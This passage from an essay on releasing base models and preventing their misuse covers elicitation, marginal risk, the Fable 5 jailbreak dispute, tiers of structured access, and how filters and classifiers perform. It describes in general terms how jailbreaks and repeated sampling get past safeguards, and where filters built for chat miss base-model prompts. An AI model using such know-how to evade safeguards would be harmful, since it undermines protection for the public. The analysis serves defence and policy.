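The AI Security Institute compares elicitation to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Wei and colleagues' results allow a rough check on this comparison, since they tested PaLM in two large sizes. The 62-billion-parameter version scored 29.9 per cent on GSM8K with step-by-step examples, while the 540-billion version scored 17.9 per cent with ordinary examples. The larger model has nearly nine times as many parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would take about nine times the compute. On that test, the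 better prompt raised the smaller model's score more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have.

On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the same prompt lowered the smaller model's score from 48.2 to 46.7, while the larger model scored 69.4 with ordinary examples. An average multiplier therefore poorly predicts how much a particular dangerous capability will improve, so a developer cannot simply add a fixed allowance to its test scores.

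Software that processes a model's output can also improve after the model is trained, just as prompts can. Wei and colleagues wrote a small program that redid the arithmetic in the model's reasoning. On a collection of mostly easy problems, it raised LaMDA's score from 57.9 to 69.3 per cent and that of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 19.1 to 42.7 per cent. Any API customer can run such a program on the text the API returns.

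Developers now train their models to reason at length, so the gains from asking a model to think step by step will no longer surprise them. But new methods, such as Karan and Du's power sampling in 2025, have continued to improve the results customers can get from base models. A developer should repeat its tests when somebody publishes a method this effective, and it should decide before launch which results would make it restrict access.

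### Everything reachable, marginal risk or what gets past the safeguards

People who agree that prompting can elicit more than a demonstration shows still disagree about which capabilities count as released. The most cautious position is to count everything that prompts can elicit with the safeguards switched off, because filters fail, customers find ways around them, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model without them. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so its only protection may be a filter that one engineer could switch off by mistake. A list of capabilities compiled without safeguards would still be accurate if that happened.

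However, such a list is too long to be the only basis for a decision. It would include insults, bad medical advice and every fact in a chemistry textbook. A developer that refused to release anything on it could not release any useful model, and refusing would not protect anyone from harm done with the models and books people already have.

One approach is to count only marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. Suppose an attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time with what is available now and would succeed 12 per cent of the time with the new model. Only the 2-point increase counts as risk from the release. If the attacker can already download an equally capable base model, the release may add no risk, and withholding the API would only hurt legitimate customers.

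How much a release appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. If five developers each raise an attacker's success rate by 2 percentage points over the previous release, the rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, although each release looks minor. OpenAI's framework avoids this for biological and chemical threats by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. But with a fixed date, abilities that everyone has had for years still count as added by a new model. Developers should probably report both comparisons. They also need to compare the effort involved, since a propagandist may gain a lot from producing the same text at a hundredth of the cost. For a base model that rarely refuses, a chat model that refuses a request is a fair baseline only if users can reliably get round the refusal.

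A third group would count the capabilities that remain reachable with current safeguards in place. This is closest to the definition above, because it describes what customers can obtain at the time. It also gives developers credit for good safeguards, whereas a list that ignores safeguards treats a company that spent months building them like one that built none. However, the list can change overnight, because ways around safeguards are also prompting methods, and people discover them after launch, as they discovered step-by-step prompting.

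A developer offering a model through an API can defensibly count as released only the capabilities that get past its safeguards, as long as it would notice a bypass and could respond before much harm was done. It still needs a list of what the model can do without safeguards to know what they block. It also needs to assess marginal risk to know which of the blocked capabilities would matter if users obtained them. A developer that has tested its base model only with the filters on doesn't know what they block or how much it would matter.

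### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic publicly disagreed over these questions, though neither of the models involved was a base model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June with the same underlying model but different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use. Its safeguards included training to decline dangerous requests and smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that detect and block potentially harmful exchanges. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

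Anthropic counted what got past the safeguards, and held that Fable 5 offered no unique offensive abilities. Counting everything users could reach without the safeguards would mean that Anthropic had released the abilities of Mythos 5 to the general public.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of the safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He explained in the letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military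 intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Unnamed officials went further than the letter. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and that officials thought Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously enough. One official told Politico, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had at first received only a request to take Fable 5 down within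 90 minutes, with no details.

Anthropic said the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the method was narrow and had turned up a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. On 30 June Anthropic added that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. It said every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

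This argument from marginal risk is strong for the reported outputs. If a weaker model that anybody can use produces the same code, attackers gained nothing new from those outputs. But the comparison does not show what else the method could have obtained. The Amazon researchers had tried it on certain software, and a method that reveals easy flaws in one program might reveal hard ones in another. The decisive test would be to apply it to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and the weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, which would answer the question, but its announcement includes no results from such a test.

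The officials' claim that the workaround gave access to the full abilities has even less public evidence behind it. Unnamed people made the claim public during a dispute in which both sides had reasons to describe the method as they did. The two sides also negotiated the solution outside public view, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. His statement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), refers to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The withdrawal is consistent with the danger having been small all along or with the classifier having removed it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more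 safeguards on the same underlying model, so its released capabilities had shrunk even though the model had not been retrained.

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is marginal risk, while the third and fourth correspond roughly to the user's budget and the methods known at the time. The scheme would also suit base models, though the scores would often be worse. If a model has no training to refuse and no filter in front of it, a harmful prompt would score high for ease and discoverability from the first day because it needs no trick to work.

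Anthropic also wrote on 12 June that somebody will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. If someone found one for Fable 5, its released capabilities would come close to those of Mythos 5 until Anthropic noticed and responded. So even by Anthropic's own criteria, the list of capabilities released with Fable 5 is provisional.

### Whether the law treats access as a release

Export law uses a narrower test for release, which is whether controlled technology has passed to a foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick's letter treats remote access through an API as a release of the model. The Commerce Department had previously taken the opposite view of remote software, holding in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code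 is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters do not think the department has that power now.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts the department's position. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or code. Under the department's own 2016 rule, merely potential access to technology is not a release. The department could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay answers this by comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude it. One customer had sued by 23 June. Lutnick's announcement a week later cited a new evaluation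 of the risks and did not address the legal theory.

The narrower legal meaning should not reassure a developer. If the critics are right, a customer who gets working attack code from an API has not received an export of the model, but still has the code. An assessment of misuse has to measure potential access, which the 2016 rule disregards, because the harm may already have happened by the time someone has actual access.

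### What withdrawing access can and cannot undo

A developer can quickly withdraw a model that it offers only through an API. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a program that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model was still answering shortly before 9:59 p.m., when the API returned an error, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Because Anthropic had not given the weights to anyone outside the company, the shutdown blocked every prompt at once, including harmful ones that nobody had discovered yet.

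The shutdown also cut off every customer, although the directive concerned foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for internal tools and automated workflows that called the models, and to check whether any outside provider was still sending requests to them. The more customers build on a model, the more disruption a shutdown causes, and the longer a developer may hesitate before ordering one. A threat to withdraw access is a weaker safeguard if carrying it out would do the developer too much damage.

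A developer that shuts down access to a model cannot take back the text customers have already received. Even the lowest paid tier for davinci-002 allows 10,000 tokens a minute, so one account running continuously could collect 43 million tokens in three days, about as long as Fable 5 was first available. That would cost less than $90 at davinci-002's price. The customer keeps any working code or instructions in that text and can use the rest to train another model.

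People also keep what they have learned about prompting. Someone who has found a prompt that gets a certain behaviour from one base model can try it on the next, or on the same model if it is offered again. Retraining, a new filter or a different model may stop the prompt from working, but the developer has to know about it first. Others who learn that a model could do something may look for the same ability in models that no one can withdraw.

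Keeping records helps with part of this. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study jailbreaks and shut down attacks, although the policy has lost it some goodwill among customers. With such records, a developer that learns of a harmful prompt in the third week can search for everyone who has used it and see what they obtained. A host that keeps no prompts or outputs can switch off its base model just as quickly, but it cannot find out what customers obtained before then.

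## Choosing who gets access and through which interface

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because customers reached it only through an API. The form of access chosen before launch determines what the developer can still do when something goes wrong and how many people can look for harmful prompts.

Developers have options besides releasing a model or keeping it private, as Girish Sastry pointed out in a 2021 essay for Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models. He proposed layers of trust, in which developers give more trusted users more access to a model's internals. In 2022, Toby Shevlane called this kind of controlled access "structured access". *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) quotes his definition, "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", which the developer builds by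 technical and often bureaucratic means. The interaction should prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

An API that withholds the weights largely prevents users from modifying the model, though they can still copy some of its abilities through distillation. Preventing harmful use is harder with a base model because it hasn't been trained to refuse, so the developer has to rely on account checks, contracts and filters.

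In 2023 Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises its steps as fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. With each step, the developer gives up some control for more openness. The API step is too coarse for a base model, because it covers both a completions endpoint open to ten known researchers and the same endpoint open to anybody with a credit card. A developer has to decide separately who gets access and what the interface lets them do.

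| Who gets access | What users gain | What the developer can see or stop | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside | Nothing directly | All use, unless someone steals the weights | Nothing |
| Vetted researchers | Experiments on the model before post-training | Prompts, outputs and accounts; it can end a single project | Results and prompting methods that researchers have learned |
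| Approved businesses | Products in which the business writes most of each prompt | The design and traffic of each product; it can close one and leave the rest | Text that customers already have |
| Anyone, through a completions endpoint | Free choice of prompt, many samples, often token probabilities | Prompts and outputs, if it keeps records; it can limit, filter, ban or shut down | Text, prompting methods and models trained on the outputs |
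| Anyone, as downloadable weights | Retraining, a view of the internals, privacy and a version that never changes | Nothing, on copies that others run | The release itself |

Keeping everyone out has a cost too, since outsiders then can't check what the developer says about the model.

The number of users matters even if vetting is bad at picking trustworthy people. Cutting the 20,000 customers of the earlier example to 200 would lower the chance that somebody stumbles on a harmful prompt from 86 per cent to 2 per cent. But researchers probe a model deliberately, so each is more likely to find one. If each of the 200 has a one in 100 chance, the chance that at least one of them finds the prompt is 87 per cent. A vetted programme therefore protects the public mainly through its members' agreement to report such a prompt to the developer and not to post it.

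### Availability and ease of use

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that debates about release concentrate on whether a model is available and neglect whether people can use it. It divides access into resourcing (the hardware and money needed to run the model), technical usability and utility.

Their example of resourcing is the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download it, but running it takes at least eight specialised processors with its parameters compressed to 8 bits each, or eleven at the original 16 bits. The processors alone cost at least $200,000 for eight or $300,000 for eleven. The base version has the same number of parameters, so it needs the same hardware. Through an API, the instruction-trained version cost about $16 per million output tokens in early 2025, so $200,000 would have bought 12.5 billion tokens, or 25 million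 answers of 500 tokens. Renting processors lowers the cost of running one's own copy, but an API is still much cheaper and easier for someone who wants a few thousand answers.

A company that hosts an open-weight base model gives people more than the public weights do, because they can use the model without running it themselves. Marks and Vollberg lost that access when their provider withdrew Llama 3.1 405B, although they could still have downloaded the model.

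Solaiman and colleagues note that a simple chat window helps people with few computer skills, including malicious ones. A base model's completions endpoint is harder for such people to use, though a malicious user can copy a prompt that somebody else has worked out.

A host can also identify users, limit how much they generate and block them, whereas nobody can monitor a model on a private machine. A hosted base model may draw some careless malicious users away from private copies to a place where the host can observe them. But a careful attacker who can afford the hardware has every reason to avoid an endpoint that keeps records.

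### What researchers need a base model for

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers and reviewed 66 papers on AI safety to find out what access to models such work requires. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in universities, said that access had a large effect on which projects they took on. In the papers, access varied with the researchers' employer. Of the 37 papers from AI companies, 26 used only models to which the researchers had internal access. One of the 18 university papers did the same, while ten used open-source models and five used an API.

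In these results, the demand for "model families" comes closest to a request for base models. These families are sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers offer them through a special research API. The smallest useful family is a base model and its post-trained version. One interviewee said that base models can be "quite powerful" but "much less reliable", and that some behaviour may appear only after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

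To find out whether post-training caused a behaviour, a researcher has to examine the model as it was before post-training. Marks and Vollberg needed a base model for this reason, as did Kissane and colleagues to study refusals and Yue and colleagues to study mathematical ability.

Researchers who cannot tell which base model they are studying have to drop comparisons between models or risk getting them wrong. Bucknall and Trager cite Jerry Wei and others, who in 2023 left out a comparison of GPT-3 with its instruction-trained successor because they could not tell whether the two had the same base model. Another author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from several sources that the model had not had any. So a research programme has to provide accurate information about the training as well as an endpoint. Interviewees also wanted model versions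 that stay the same, and one had heard complaints about models changing halfway through an analysis.

A completions endpoint would be enough for only some of these researchers. It suits experiments like Marks and Vollberg's, where the evidence is the text or number the model returns. Kissane and colleagues had to measure and alter the model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights or an unusually permissive interface. Sastry suggested treating model internals like medical records, with the developer running analyses that researchers submit, so that the researchers never hold the data.

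Open-weight base models already serve much of this research better than an API does. The case for opening a company's closed base model is strongest for behaviour that only the most capable models show. Seven of the 12 interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in large models, and in 2023 some found the best open models too weak to be worth studying for their purposes. The gap has changed since then, so researchers who ask for a closed base model should be able to explain what they can't study with the best open one.

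### Selective access to GPT-4's base model

OpenAI gave researchers it chose access to the GPT-4 base model through a small research programme, but never offered the model to ordinary customers. Zhao and colleagues gained access through the programme and published benchmark scores.

Somebody asked on a public forum what people with access to the model had learned. Only the independent researcher who had found it sensitive to flawed prompts answered from first-hand use. That researcher had explored the model deeply only twice and was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to publish any outputs. Most other answers repeated accounts from testers and journalists. OpenAI kept nearly complete control of the model, but outsiders learned little they could check.

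A developer could keep most of that control and still let researchers publish more. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research should decide which projects get access, and that confidentiality agreements should cover more sensitive access, though they acknowledge that these agreements can restrict what researchers publish. For a base model, a reasonable rule would be to allow publication of outputs by default and require review only for harmful material and the prompts that produced it. The programme should also admit some people for their skill at prompting, since OpenAI's experts in chemistry and disinformation got little out of the base model.

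### Approved users and the full model

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving two groups of customers different models. Everyday users would get a model with hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security removed. Approved users, such as virologists, security professionals and people who test models for dangers, would get the "unrestricted, base model" through the same kind of API. In the paper's tests, the removal also took away some introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, so people who defend against attacks would lose a useful tool without access to the full version.

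"Base model" here means the model before knowledge is removed. Li and colleagues tested their method on two chat models, which had already been post-trained, so the proposal is not specifically about text predictors. It would still suit text predictors, because a jailbreak cannot recover knowledge that a model no longer has, and this matters more when the model has no trained refusals.

The plan depends on what banks call "Know Your Customer" checks, in which the developer verifies who its customers are and what they intend. Intent is harder to verify than identity, because a virologist who wants to make a weapon may have the same degree and employer as one who wants to make a vaccine, and may ask similar questions.

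Companies' programmes in 2026 use similar checks but relax restrictions in a different way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have trusted-access programmes that vet users for advanced capabilities and monitor account activity, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Admission to such a programme does not necessarily include access to a base model. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for example, gives vetted customers "a less restricted version of our services" and does not mention base models.

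The programme is open to select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the models. The institutions it admits get more detailed answers on subjects that have both peaceful and harmful uses, but the service still blocks answers associated with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. A researcher without an institution has no obvious way to get access.

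These two designs fail differently. In Li and colleagues' scheme, an ordinary customer who gets past every safeguard reaches a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, but a dishonest approved user gets everything. OpenAI's block on weapons still applies to a dishonest approved user, but the company does not claim to have removed any knowledge from the models its ordinary customers use, so its protection depends on refusals and filters that work. A company running a similar programme for a base model would have to do all the blocking outside the model, because a base model has not been trained to refuse.

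### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators need more than ordinary researchers because they have to estimate the worst that a model could do. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for them:

| Level | Access to the model |
|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, including the model's written reasoning; saved versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; filters that evaluators can switch off |
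| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning without filters, control of the sampling method, token probabilities and the responses of the safety filters |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus the model's internal activity, training with a custom objective and full access to the filters |

The higher levels also include more information about the model's training and the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match the terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods in the EU Code of Practice, and that leading companies could provide AL2 today. They recommend at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3.

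The scheme does not name base models, but a base model is the version saved at the end of pretraining, so evaluators could request it under AL1. They should request it whenever the developer plans to sell access to it, because tests of a helpful-only version can miss what a well-prompted base model does.

Customers using davinci-002 through an ordinary completions endpoint could set the temperature, request token probabilities and pay for fine-tuning. This gave them some form of three of the four things that AL2 adds, although OpenAI may have screened their training data. The public therefore had deeper access to this old commercial model than many evaluators get to a new one.

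A developer that opens a more capable base model to the public should decide each of these options separately. Token probabilities are useful to researchers, but they make power sampling possible and can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Offering them only to vetted users would preserve most of their scientific value.

### When comparable weights are already public

Critics of restricted access argue that vetting is pointless if anyone can download a comparable base model and run it without review. The evidence for their premise has grown stronger. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra reports that her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of leading models, and their safeguards trivial and cheap to remove. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation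 and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say China's adoption of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States.

Because anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from open chat models, a malicious user can choose between open base models and open chat models that no longer refuse requests. The chat models are easier to use. A new base model adds something for this user only if it is more useful to them than both. A developer that compares its model only with other base models will therefore overestimate the danger of releasing it.

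The answer to the critics is that the value of restricting access depends on the capability gap between open and closed models, which differs from one harm to another. "Quite comparable" is a general judgement about a few models in biology, and it can be true even if the best closed model is far better than any open one at breaking into computers. Where a new model would help attackers more than the best open one does, restricting access keeps that advantage from them until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. If that takes eight months, software companies have eight months to fix vulnerabilities and governments have the same time to prepare.

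If there is no gap, restricting access mostly burdens honest users. Even then, a developer that opens an API can still monitor and limit use, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model after launch (Toh and Jain). If it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for downloaded copies.

The main concern with publishing a base model is that anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it, and nobody else can then filter its output or close the user's account. Part of the case against publishing the most capable models is that researchers have stripped the safety training from a large chat model for under $200, but this has little bearing on base models, which have no such training. A company that publishes a model more capable than any other open one also raises the level of capability available to everyone, and the next developer can cite the release as a reason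 not to restrict its own model.

Toh and Jain want public bodies to assign models to tiers, with broad access for education, registered access for research and development, and recorded access for vetted organisations at the frontier. Each model would go in the highest tier indicated by any criterion, so a company could not get easier terms for a powerful model by calling it educational. For now, developers mostly assign the tiers themselves. RAND treats managed access as only one layer of protection against biological attacks, alongside screening orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse and a quick response. Getting information from a model is a small step towards such an attack, but text is a much larger part of what a propagandist needs, so protection against propaganda depends more on controlling access to the model.

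### Two hypothetical models

Suppose a developer has tested two base models against the best open-weight models, putting equal effort into the prompts for each. Model A is no better than the open models at any task used as a proxy for serious harm. Model B is about equal to them in chemistry and propaganda, but it completes 35 of 100 practice break-ins, compared with 10 for the best open model.

| Access | Model A, behind the open-weight frontier | Model B, ahead of it in computer security |
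|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Yes, for a check of the developer's comparison | Yes, before anyone else, at AL2 |
| Vetted researchers | Yes, with few conditions | Yes, with identity checks, records and a duty to report harmful prompts |
| Approved businesses | Yes | Only products with a fixed purpose and output too limited for attack code |
| Public completions endpoint | Yes, with accounts, usage limits and records | No, until open models catch up or tested safeguards remove the advantage |
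| Downloadable weights | Defensible, if fine-tuned versions are also no better than the alternatives | No |

The condition on Model A's weights is needed because prompting tests do not cover what fine-tuning could add. The developer also has to check each harm separately, because a small model with an unusual amount of virology in its training data could outperform other models on the task relevant to a particular harm, even if it scores below them on every general benchmark.

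The developer should set a date or an event for reviewing Model B's restrictions, such as the release of a stronger open-weight model. Otherwise the restrictions may outlast the lead over open-weight models that justified them, and researchers will keep having to apply for access when they could download a model at least as good.

Many real models will fall between the two. If Model B had completed 12 break-ins instead of 35, the difference could easily be due to chance with only 100 tasks, and the developer would not know which column applied. It could run more tasks, or give access to vetted researchers first and open the endpoint later. It should not start by releasing the weights, because it could not recall them if a later test found a real gap.

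## Controlling misuse when the model has not been trained to refuse

The provider of a post-trained model can usually rely on it to refuse plainly harmful requests, and can use filters and staff to handle the rest. A base model continues whatever document the customer writes, and customers can write one in which nobody refuses. Its provider therefore has to prevent misuse mostly through the service around the model, by reviewing customers' plans, checking their identities, limiting how much they generate, filtering prompts and outputs, looking for patterns across an account, and closing accounts. A developer that starts early enough can also keep some dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

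### What OpenAI saw in the GPT-3 years

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews the first two years of the GPT-3 API. The company had built its rules and detection around dangers researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content written with GPT-3 and malware written with Codex, its model for code. It stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes were much more varied than disinformation. Some promoted dubious medical products through spam, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI admits that it took longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

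"Hundreds" includes only the people OpenAI caught. OpenAI published no statistics on incidents, so outsiders can't tell what share of customers this was or how many went unnoticed. Spammers are also easier to notice than someone who wants one dangerous answer, because spammers generate so much text. The review is good evidence that a provider should expect a lot of petty misuse it hasn't planned for, but only weak evidence that serious misuse was rare.

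Early on, OpenAI limited the length of outputs because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. In a later pilot study of long-form generation, these limits had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

OpenAI also reports that developers overwhelmingly preferred its instruction-trained models to the original GPT-3. Most businesses have therefore had little reason to use a base model since 2022. The remaining customers probably include many researchers and writers, and some people who want a model that won't refuse. If so, harmful requests may be a larger share of a base model's traffic than of a chat model's, though no published figures show this.

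### Declared uses, identities and limits

OpenAI reviewed customers' intended uses and tested unfamiliar ones with a few customers first. But an applicant can describe a harmless product and then build a different one. Reviewers can also only ask about misuse they have thought of, and questions about political propaganda would not have stopped the people selling medical products.

A declared use is still useful because the provider can compare it with the traffic. If a company that said it would summarise insurance letters starts generating forum posts in Russian, the provider should investigate. This comparison works well for a product in which the business writes most of each prompt, but badly for a completions endpoint sold for "experiments", since almost any traffic fits that description.

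Identity checks mainly make the other controls harder to evade. Limits and bans apply to accounts, so someone with ten accounts has ten times the limit and still has nine accounts after one is banned. A payment card is a weak check because people can use several cards or someone else's. Government documents or proof of employment are harder to fake, but requiring them excludes some honest customers. Even a good check fails if someone steals a vetted customer's API key, because the service then treats the thief as the customer.

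Rate limits are effective against misuse that needs volume. A spammer who can send a tenth as many messages does roughly a tenth of the damage. Rate limits do much less against someone with a single goal. A customer on davinci-002's lowest paid tier, which allows 10,000 tokens a minute, could generate 1,000 answers of 500 tokens in 50 minutes. To make that take a week, the provider would have to lower the limit to about 50 tokens a minute, which would make the service too slow for most other customers.

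### Filters when harmful requests are rare

A filter is usually a classifier that scores how likely each text is to be harmful. The provider chooses the threshold score at which the service acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also more harmless text.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If each flag takes two minutes to check, reviewing them all requires about 42 people working eight-hour days. If 1,000 requests were harmful, about 9 per cent of the flags would be correct.

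Now suppose the company sends everything the filter flags to a second, slower filter, which recognises 90 per cent of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly keeps 1 per cent of the harmless ones:

| | All requests | Flagged by the first filter | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 | 86 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share that is harmful | 0.001% | 0.9% | 46% |

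One person can check the remaining flags in just over six hours, but the company misses 14 harmful requests a day instead of 5. It can catch some of these by lowering the first filter's threshold, since a false alarm at that stage only leads to a check by the second filter. The calculation assumes that the second filter doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same kinds of harmless text, such as passages from a textbook on poisons, the second filter removes far fewer false alarms.

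*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives figures for a real system of this kind, which filters requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that scores the protected model's internal activity while it writes. When the score gets too high, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. This second stage relies on the probe and the classifier making independent mistakes, and their mistakes were more independent than those of two classifiers.

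Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, recording what it would have refused. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. In the example above, that would be 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 refusals a day, and at least 98 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes. A mistaken refusal annoys one customer once, so a provider might accept this rate for blocking answers automatically, but it could not close accounts on such evidence.

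Anthropic's newer classifiers improve on the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version refused an additional 0.38 per cent of a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19. That version also increased computation by 23 per cent. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the increase for the new version at about 1 per cent.

The new system also resisted attack better. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got all eight. This doesn't prove the system is safe, since experts using automated tools did find such an attack on an earlier two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that the whole system's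 robustness depends mainly on its classifiers, which is encouraging for anyone protecting a model without refusal training.

A small host probably can't build all this and may install a public filter instead. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested two on dangerous biology prompts. ShieldGemma-9B detected 50.9 per cent of them, while Llama-Guard-3-8B detected 84.5 per cent but also rejected 11.3 per cent of harmless prompts. Neither could reliably distinguish toxin design from legitimate protein engineering. The paper found that domain knowledge mattered more than filter size, so a host worried about biology should prioritize a filter made for biology over a larger one.

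### Filters built for chat

All the models that Cunningham and colleagues protected were chat models. Their training examples were exchanges between a user and an assistant, and they used WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, to set thresholds in their experiments. There are several reasons to expect such filters to do worse on a base model, though this is an inference and not a tested result.

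A prompt for a base model does not have to contain a request. It can be the first half of a laboratory manual, or a headline and the opening of an article, and the objectionable material may appear only in the model's continuation. To generate propaganda, for example, Goldstein and colleagues used prompts that consisted mostly of sample articles. A filter trained to recognise harmful requests may miss such prompts.

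Filters may also raise more false alarms on documents than on chats, because honest customers of a base model may be continuing a crime novel or studying extremist forums. If a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of chats wrongly flags 1 per cent of such documents, the 10,000 daily false alarms in the example become 100,000.

The prompt and the output are also less distinct than in a chat, since a customer can write the first half of a passage and have the model write the rest. Each half may look harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate input and output filters with one that reads the output together with the prompt, and this halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses. Reading the two together probably helps even more with a base model.

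A prompt filter should catch some attacks more easily, such as the harmful demonstrations that Wang and colleagues placed before their 240 questions, because the demonstrations are themselves harmful text. But the three plain question-and-answer pairs made the models comply even more often, and a filter can't block those without blocking ordinary use. It has to detect the harmful question itself or the model's answer.

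Developers already treat the form of the text as important. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) measures false alarms separately for short prompts, conversations with several turns and long texts. OpenAI complained in 2022 that the prompts in academic safety tests often differed in style from those of real customers. A provider of a base model should therefore collect documents like those its customers will send and, before launch, measure the filter's errors separately on bare openings, prompts with demonstrations and long documents. A probe also needs retraining for each model because it reads that model's internal activity. Any company running the base model on its own machines can do this retraining.

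### Accounts as a whole

A filter that judges one output at a time is weak against a customer who samples repeatedly. Suppose it has a 95 per cent chance of catching each harmful output, independently of the others. Someone who gets the model to write 100 harmful answers will receive about five of them. The chance that the filter stops all 100 is 0.6 per cent.

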